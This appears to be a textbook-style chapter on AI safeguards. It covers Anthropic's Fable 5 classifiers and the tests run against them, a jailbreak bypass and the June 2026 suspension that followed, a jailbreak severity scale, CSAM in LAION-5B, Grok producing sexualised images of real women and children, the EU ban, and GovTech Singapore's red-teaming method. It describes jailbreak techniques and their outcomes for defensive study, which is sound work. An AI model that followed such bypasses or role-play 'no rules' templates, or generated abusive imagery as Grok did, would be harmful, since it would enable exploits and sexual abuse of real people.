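#### Attempts to break the safeguards

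Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. The table lists the main tests before release.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
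| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on Firefox, and several simpler tasks |
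| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The bug bounties are probably the least informative evidence, although they look the most impressive. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, and most never attacked Fable 5 itself. The AI Security Institute made more progress in days than the public did in 1,000 hours. It could not reliably get the model through a complete long attack before Anthropic released it, but was still trying at that point. The institute also warned against using the hours it spent to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had needed time to adapt its methods.

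### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Much security work is dual use, so Anthropic could not block all cybersecurity requests. After Fable 5 returned in July, the company published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
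| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, installing updates, investigating an attack | Allow |

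Some of the boundaries are narrow. For instance, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. The boundary for finding flaws is even harder to apply because it depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever another company releases a better one. A request to check code for mistakes also looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's error or a flaw that only a top specialist would notice, and the classifier has to judge the request before anyone knows what the model will find.

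Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly harmful), and the worst ones usually score above 0.8. A developer that blocks only requests scoring above 0.8 will miss any harmful request that scores lower. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 will catch most of those, but it will also block many harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.8. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model.

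The margin also weakens jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may only get the user into the margin, where the model will do something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. A larger margin forces an attacker to disguise a dangerous request more thoroughly, but it also hinders people who are not attacking anything.

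### Why most flagged requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier detects 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 flagged requests is harmful. The table repeats the calculation with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

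| Out of one million requests | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| All requests flagged | 10,098 | About 1,099 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 1% | 9% |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 |

Cutting false positives by 90% would spare about 9,000 people an unnecessary block, while improving detection from 99% to 100% would catch one more harmful request. That request might matter more than all the unnecessary blocks if it came from someone building a weapon, so a developer cannot choose between the two improvements by counting errors alone.

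A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a probe produces the 10,098 flags, and a better but more expensive classifier then examines only those requests. If it clears nine in ten of the harmless requests and confirms 99% of the harmful ones, about 1,000 harmless and 98 harmful requests remain flagged. That is nearly the result in the table's last column, with one more harmful request missed, and the developer runs the expensive classifier on only 1% of traffic.

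A flag is also weak evidence against the person who triggered it. With 1% false positives and each request coming from a different person, a company that suspended every flagged account would suspend about 100 honest customers for each malicious one. Switching to a weaker model is milder and better suits the uncertainty. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but security professionals will trigger them too.

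Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious and 5% of the million fell back to Opus, at least 499 of every 500 fallbacks would have affected someone with no bad intentions. Anthropic would not count all of these as mistakes, because it means to block high-risk dual-use work whoever asks for it. The 99% in the example assumes that attackers do not adapt, but someone with a working jailbreak can send a thousand harmful requests and have nearly all of them answered.

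### The August 2026 biology update

Biology had the broadest safeguards at launch. Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, so it treated people who asked what a blood test meant much like people who asked about modifying viruses. It did this because it preferred releasing Fable 5 with crude classifiers to delaying it by weeks or months.

On 7 August the company narrowed the block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised constitution. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians get more help with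 their work.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. To show why dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones, it cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request to isolate those components could reasonably block it.

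The 85% figure describes how often the system now interferes, not how many dangerous requests it lets through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate. A developer can reduce fallbacks by lowering its standards. The detailed new rules make that explanation less likely here, but a detection rate would have ruled it out.

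### What the screening costs legitimate users

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said it rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards, according to SC Media. Anthropic itself classifies secure coding as benign. Defenders can apply to use Opus 4.8 with fewer restrictions, but it lacks the abilities that make Mythos 5 valuable to them.

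Business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' services. The company says it uses the data only for safety, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Keeping the data helps Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests, but a hospital would have to check that this storage is consistent with its promises to patients before using the models.

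The screening also makes the model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Turning the safeguards off would not solve the problem, because the score would apply to a product the public cannot use. Builders have to test the model on their own kind of work, with the classifiers running.

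Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks many of the complaints wrongly compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic was never going to give everyone. Without the classifiers, the public would have had only Opus 4.8, so a user who falls back to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than one who uses Opus all the time. This is a good answer to a programmer annoyed by an occasional interruption, but a weaker one to a security company whose requests nearly all fall back, and which pays Fable 5's higher prices and accepts the data retention for the rest.

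### The suspension of June 2026

Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June it ordered Anthropic, under export-control powers, to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

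Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that all safeguards in the industry have narrow jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly every new release would be stopped.

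Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work within the safety margin, but not to any of the model's special abilities.

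That comparison is persuasive about the flaws in the report, but it is weaker evidence about what the same method might have done with harder software, where Fable 5's underlying model is far ahead of the others. Officials who had just learned of the bypass could not have known how far it extended, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. Nationality was a strange criterion, though, because the order cut off foreign companies that were defending their own systems, while its terms would not have affected an American criminal's access.

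Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks.

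The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, although by Anthropic's account the bypass it fixes had given attackers nothing new. CyberScoop expected defensive security work with Fable 5 to become even harder. It also quoted Christopher Padilla, a former US export-control official, who welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the government's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

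Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening, three days after its release. A company can prepare for this by testing a second model and making sure its software can switch to it. Opus 4.8 would have been an adequate substitute for many of Anthropic's customers.

### Log4Shell and the jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a rating system of similar scope.

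An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however well it does on the others.

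Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe, because attackers would have gained something they could get nowhere else. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

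Log4Shell also shows a weakness in adding up scores. A technique that finds a single flaw scores zero for breadth, even if the flaw affects a vast number of computers. The draft therefore lets assessors raise the final score if the output is dangerous enough in itself, though they may never lower it. This rule is sensible, but it makes the most alarming cases depend on judgement, which the scale was supposed to reduce.

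The bypass Amazon reported would presumably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic thus helped to write a standard under which its own incident hardly counts. Amazon is also among the partners, which offers some protection against a definition that favors Anthropic. A scale based on existing tools still has the same drawback as DeepSeek's lowest release tier, because each capable new model makes the next jailbreak look less serious.

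### Restricting one model or assessing the whole system

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking ability belongs to a model together with its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The June suspension instead treated this ability as something one model has and others lack. The researchers consider restricting models necessary but not sufficient, and think current tests often measure the wrong thing.

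In their first experiment, on jailbreak scores, five copies of a small model (1.2 billion parameters) attacked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and shared what they learned over 15 rounds. Each target faced 225 attacks. An AI judge rated 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers marked as successes and looked for instructions that someone could use to cause harm. GPT-4o had given such instructions in 45.8% of all attacks and Claude in none. The judge had often counted Claude's neatly organised refusals as compliance.

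A single person made those decisions and kept no answer-by-answer record, which is a serious weakness. The team therefore ran three automated graders with a published scoring guide. All three showed a large gap in the same direction, although they rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak score above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference.

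In the second experiment, the team hid nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had the same small model look for them. With a harness that included hand-written search patterns and test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. Crediting the model with all nine would have been badly misleading, since the result came almost entirely from conventional software.

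This result is better evidence about measurement than about danger. The team had refined the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and nobody would choose it over Mythos 5 for a real attack. Riegler and colleagues cite stronger evidence from AgentFlow, another research system. With the model fixed, scores on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow's automatically improved harness, with an open-weight model, then found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. In Anthropic's Firefox test, by contrast, the harness stayed the same, and changing the model from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 raised the success rate tenfold. Someone who controls only the model or only the harness therefore controls much of the risk, but not all of it.

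Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time, though perhaps not much. In April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute found that another developer's model had roughly matched it on expert cyber tasks. Riegler and colleagues also concede that holding a model back is a reasonable precaution if its developer cannot know the upper limit of what it can do. A developer's tests show only what its own harness could get out of the model, and someone else may get more.

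They want whoever builds a harness to assess what the model and harness can do together, because that party controls the combination and can best foresee the results. The duty would fall on companies, testers and buyers who rely on capability figures. Criminals would ignore it, so there is still a case for screening requests to a model like Fable 5.

### Fable 5.2 and wider vetted access

Anthropic kept the two-product design as its models improved. It reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests. The company also put a probe and a second classifier on Claude Opus 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that these checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. So an uploaded document can trigger a fallback even when the user's question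 is harmless.

Anthropic released the latest pair on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. The price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. The larger change for defenders and biologists is that organisations can now apply for Mythos through two expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In June, Anthropic offered it to existing Glasswing partners and a few selected researchers.

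Wider access should help many of the people whom Fable 5 frustrated. It also removes the need for classifiers to make a decision they make badly, because a request to test a company's defences rarely contains proof of who sent it. However, Anthropic then has to check more organisations and protect more accounts from theft.

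## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery: Stable Diffusion and Grok

Requests about security and biology are hard to screen because defenders and criminals often ask for the same things. Requests for sexual images of children don't raise this problem, since almost nobody outside police work and safety testing has a legitimate reason to make one. Whether a sexual image of an adult is acceptable depends on whether that person agreed to it, which a model cannot tell from a photo.

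In 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse images in the training data for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with open weights. In January 2026 users of the social network X had Grok, a hosted chatbot, edit photos to undress the people in them and post the results publicly. The product's design contributed much to this failure.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the open web. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, funded its development, according to 404 Media. Because the list held only links, anyone training a model on it had to download the images from the original sites, which included social networks and pornography sites.

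*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used four methods to search the dataset. The main one, perceptual hashing, reduces a picture to a short fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA tool compares these fingerprints with those of known abuse images in child-protection organisations' databases. The second method, cryptographic hashing, finds only exact copies. Neither method can recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, so Thiel also looked for entries that closely resembled others and used classifiers to find new candidates.

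These methods let the researchers work without viewing abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could.

The search covered more than 32 million entries and found more than 3,000 suspected cases. Outside experts confirmed about a third of them, or 1,008 images, some of which appeared more than once. *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (The Register, 2023) reports that the researchers said this was probably "a significant undercount". Scaling the count up to five billion entries would be a mistake, because the researchers deliberately focused parts of the search where abuse images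 were likely.

LAION, the organisation that compiled the list, took its datasets offline while it investigated. Some developers had been pointing out abuse images on discussion forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The following year LAION republished the dataset with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* describes. Removing the links helped anyone starting a new model, but it could not change copies of the old list or models already trained on it. Many people who made explicit images also disliked the later, more heavily filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and kept using version 1.5.

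A developer could have caught the known images before training by running the same fingerprint check that Thiel ran afterwards. This check is one of the few safeguards in the field that are inexpensive, well established and almost free of false positives.

### How a model combines harmless images

Deleting every illegal image from the training dataset would still leave much of the danger, because a generator can learn to produce abuse images without being trained on any. The 1,008 confirmed images, about one in every five million links in the dataset, may still have made the model's output worse.

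An image model that has learned from photos of astronauts and photos of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and it makes image generators much more useful. It also lets some models produce sexual abuse imagery by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of guidelines from the child-safety non-profit Thorn, therefore treats this combination as a risk even when every training image is lawful.

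An earlier draft of the measures, Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, advises developers to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. It also advises that models that make people look younger should not be trained on any adult sexual content.

Developers of general image generators usually lose less by removing pornography from the training data than by removing images of children. Customers expect to illustrate school textbooks and birthday cards, and few of them need explicit images. A company that sells an adult-content generator would have to remove the images of children instead. Either way, the developer depends on classifiers to judge age and sexual content, and these classifiers will make mistakes with teenagers and swimwear.

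As with filtered text about weapons, anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. Thorn reports that offenders already fine-tune openly shared models on existing abuse images to make new pictures of the same child. This works even if the original developer made no mistake, though it takes less work if the model already combines the two concepts.

### Thorn's measures for developers and hosting sites

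Thorn wrote the guidelines with All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, and a working group of AI companies that first met in July 2023. The cover of the finished paper lists seven companies, including Stability AI, Amazon's AWS AI and the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai. The paper divides a model's life into development, deployment and maintenance. The table shows the draft's main measures for the first two stages.

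| Stage | Measure | Who should do it | Hosted or open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Avoid data sources known to carry abuse images | Model developers | Both |
| Development | Scan for abuse images, remove them and report them | Developers and sites that host datasets | Both |
| Development | Separate images of children from adult sexual content | Developers and sites that host datasets | Both |
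| Development | Attack the model repeatedly during training and fix what turns up | Model developers | Both |
| Development | Mark generated images so that others can identify them | Model developers | Both |
| Deployment | Scan prompts, uploads and outputs for abuse | Developers and sites that host models | Hosted only |
| Deployment | Assess a model before offering it to users | Sites that host models | Both |

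Police search seized material for children who are in danger now, and realistic generated images add to what they have to search. In 2023 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received reports containing more than 100 million files. A reliable mark on generated images would let investigators set them aside sooner, although some of them depict real victims. For open models, Thorn suggests training the model to put an invisible watermark in everything it produces, which is harder to switch off than a separate watermarking program. Offenders can still try to remove the watermark.

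The assessment by hosting sites sorts models into four groups: those that cannot produce abuse images, those that can when a user asks, those that do so unprompted, and those built for that purpose. Under the draft, a site should refuse the purpose-built models. It should hold back the other capable ones until someone has fixed them, or let people use them only on the site, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights.

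Maintenance means looking after a model once it is in use. The reporting buttons that the draft asks for help with this, because users often notice a failure first. Thorn keeps a list of fingerprints of models known to produce abuse images, so that a hosting site can recognise a copy uploaded under another name.

These commitments are all voluntary. Outsiders can check whether a site still offers a model on Thorn's list, but not whether a developer scanned its training data or kept the two kinds of image apart. A company could make its commitment more credible by publishing which datasets it scanned, which tools it used, and how many matches it reported.

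### Limits on lawful testing

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to obtain the output it is meant to block. With child sexual abuse images, a successful test may itself be a crime. Thorn warns that attempting to generate them may break local law, and advises developers to consult lawyers first. US federal law requires some online service providers to report and preserve any abuse images they find, so testers need a procedure for this before they begin.

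Thorn's alternative is propensity testing, which lets a developer assess whether a model can make abuse images without generating any. The developer tests whether the model can make adult sexual content and, in a separate test, whether it can make realistic pictures of children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts it learned separately, it can probably make abuse images too.

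This test is better at warning of a risk than at proving a model safe. Thorn itself notes that researchers do not fully understand when models combine concepts. The test also reveals little about refusals and classifiers, because a model with both abilities may block the combination reliably, or only when the request uses obvious words. OpenAI could find the worst case for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it on dangerous biology, but an equivalent test for an image model would need a collection of child abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries.

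Testing for sexual images of adults is easier because a developer can ask adult volunteers for permission to use their photos and then try to get the model to undress them.

### What Grok users did in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, where Grok has a public account. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it. From late December 2025, many asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

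In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate from a random sample.

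| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates covered by the estimate | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
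| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The two totals differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children, and used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the group did not assess whether people had consented, so three million is not a count of victims or of illegal images.

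The figure for children is the most serious and the least precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. A third study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 2% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That percentage covers all images, not only sexualised ones, so it doesn't contradict the other group's 0.5%. Even by the lowest of these figures, the abuse was on a scale that earlier tools had not reached in public. One of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

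### The controls xAI and X changed

At the start of January, X's safety account warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content with Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Particle.news also reports that the companies blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

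Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, had found that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

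X was also slow to remove existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images remained available to anyone with their direct URL even after the posts were deleted. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit generated images on Grok's platform.

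Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain, India and the United States also opened investigations. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) published updates on its Grok investigation and on how X handles reports of hate and terror content.

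### Faults in the model and choices in the product

Grok's model could turn a photo of a clothed stranger into a sexual image, and neither its training nor any filter reliably stopped this. Better refusal training would have helped. A filter that looks for the word "bikini" would miss a request for a leotard, but a classifier could have helped by comparing the uploaded photo with the finished image, because the harm lies in the change between them.

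The rest came from decisions about the product. Users could submit a photo of someone else without showing that the person had agreed. The account was open to everyone, and it published each result on a social network, often under the victim's own post. A private tool using the same model could have produced the same pictures, but it would not have shown them to the victim's friends and colleagues or shown other users how to make them. The sharp fall after 8 January supports this view, because X achieved it by changing who could use the feature. Charging for access still did not protect women from harassers who had subscriptions.

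In many products, the model developer and the application builder could each blame the other for such a failure. But xAI trained the model, ran its servers and owned the social network, so it could have acted at any of those points. It could also turn off image editing for everyone while it repaired the safeguards, which no developer of an open-weight model can do.

An application builder that adds photo editing to its product faces the same decisions on a smaller scale. Even without access to the model's weights, it can restrict editing to the user's own pictures, keep results private by default, and screen the output itself in case the model developer's safeguards fail.

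### The EU ban on generating such material

The Grok case led European lawmakers to ban systems that make this material. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament each added a version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final version is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

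It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Its duties fall on providers and deployers. Providers put an AI system on the market, whether they trained the model themselves or built a product on someone else's, and deployers use a system that a provider supplies.

| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
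| Provider of a system meant to make the forbidden material | Always |
| Provider of any other system | When users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Deployer | When it uses a system for the purpose of making the material |

A company that sells a general image generator can therefore comply without making abuse impossible. Its safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, using classifiers, limiting use and providing a way to report abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company that fixed one of its apps but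 left another unprotected would have trouble meeting that duty.

The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a provider released its system, and the text mentions open-source releases. A provider is not responsible for results that require significant technical modification, but the text does not specify whether an hour of fine-tuning counts as significant. If it does, the duty would fall on whoever offers the fine-tuned version, who may be anonymous.

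The ban usually does not cover someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo, because the AI Act does not treat people using AI for private purposes as deployers. Criminal law has to deal with those cases. For images of adults, the ban also covers only intimate body parts and sexually explicit activity, not partly nude pictures that show neither. The so-called "Grok amendment" would therefore probably have left many of the bikini images from January lawful. The narrow definition avoids banning virtual fitting rooms in clothes shops and simulated mammograms in hospitals, both of which the regulation mentions.

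The ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a defence for people acting with a legitimate right. The European Union gives adversarial testing for compliance as an example. Without such testing, a developer would struggle to show that its safeguards work. The defence depends on each country's law, so a developer with testers in several countries has to check the law in each.

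The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Grok on X meets both criteria. National authorities handle most other systems, including independent websites built to undress people in photos. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that days before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

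NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online in the EU on the first day of the ban. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. One day is too short to judge the law, which allows fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but large fines may not deter website owners whom nobody can find. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. Regulators can reach app stores and advertising networks more easily than anonymous website owners, and these companies can cut off many of the sites' customers.

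## Testing the application instead of the model: Singapore's public sector

Application builders take a model whose safeguards they did not design and add instructions, documents, tools and filters, any of which can change how it behaves. The model's developer cannot test these products before they are built. In July 2025 GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, published a method for testing the finished product. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its trial on two chatbots that were about to open to the public.

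### Deciding what counts as harm

The GovTech method begins with a written list of risks. A builder can draw on public catalogues and the law, but then has to decide which risks matter for its product. A company that makes aircraft parts has little reason to worry about hate speech from its technical assistant, but a wrong specification could be dangerous. The maker of a companion chatbot might tolerate occasional factual mistakes but not hateful remarks. Goh and colleagues advise having legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the list, and splitting a risk into smaller ones only when they need different remedies.

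| GovTech's category | Risks it includes | Why it matters to a government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm, other misconduct | It can distress users and damage the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical advice | People may act on unqualified advice because it comes from the government |
| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | The public expects civil servants to be neutral |

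GovTech's examples of risky prompts include a request to summarise a parliamentary debate, which few model developers would block. Another example asks whether it is safe to take a common painkiller with an antihistamine. A hospital's chatbot may need to answer that question, but a chatbot about housing grants should probably send the user to a pharmacist. GovTech therefore chooses tests to suit each product, and would not run the medical ones on a chatbot that teaches biology.

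The list has no category for leaks of personal data, unwanted actions or mistakes about the service, such as a wrong deadline for a grant. The team concentrated on what chatbots write, so a builder whose product can look up or change records needs further tests.

### Writing and scoring 35,200 prompts

The team wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts, then used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. An attack template wraps a request in a known jailbreak, such as a role-play in which the model supposedly has no rules. Goh and colleagues recommend prompts that resemble real conversations, target one risk each, vary in form and use local language. GovTech's prompts include Singlish, a colloquial English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, because a model trained mainly on Western text may not recognise a Singlish insult.

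Test software sends every prompt to the complete application and checks only the answers. This black-box test works on any chatbot and measures what users will encounter, but it cannot show which safeguard produced a good answer. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had supplied a version without classifiers. An application builder can do something similar on a smaller scale by turning off its own filter in a private copy and rerunning the prompts.

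The safety score is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts. If 1,552 of 1,600 answers are safe, the score is 97%. But if all 48 unsafe answers came from a group of 100 prompts about medical advice, the score for that group would be only 52%. The GovTech method accounts for this by breaking scores down by risk and severity.

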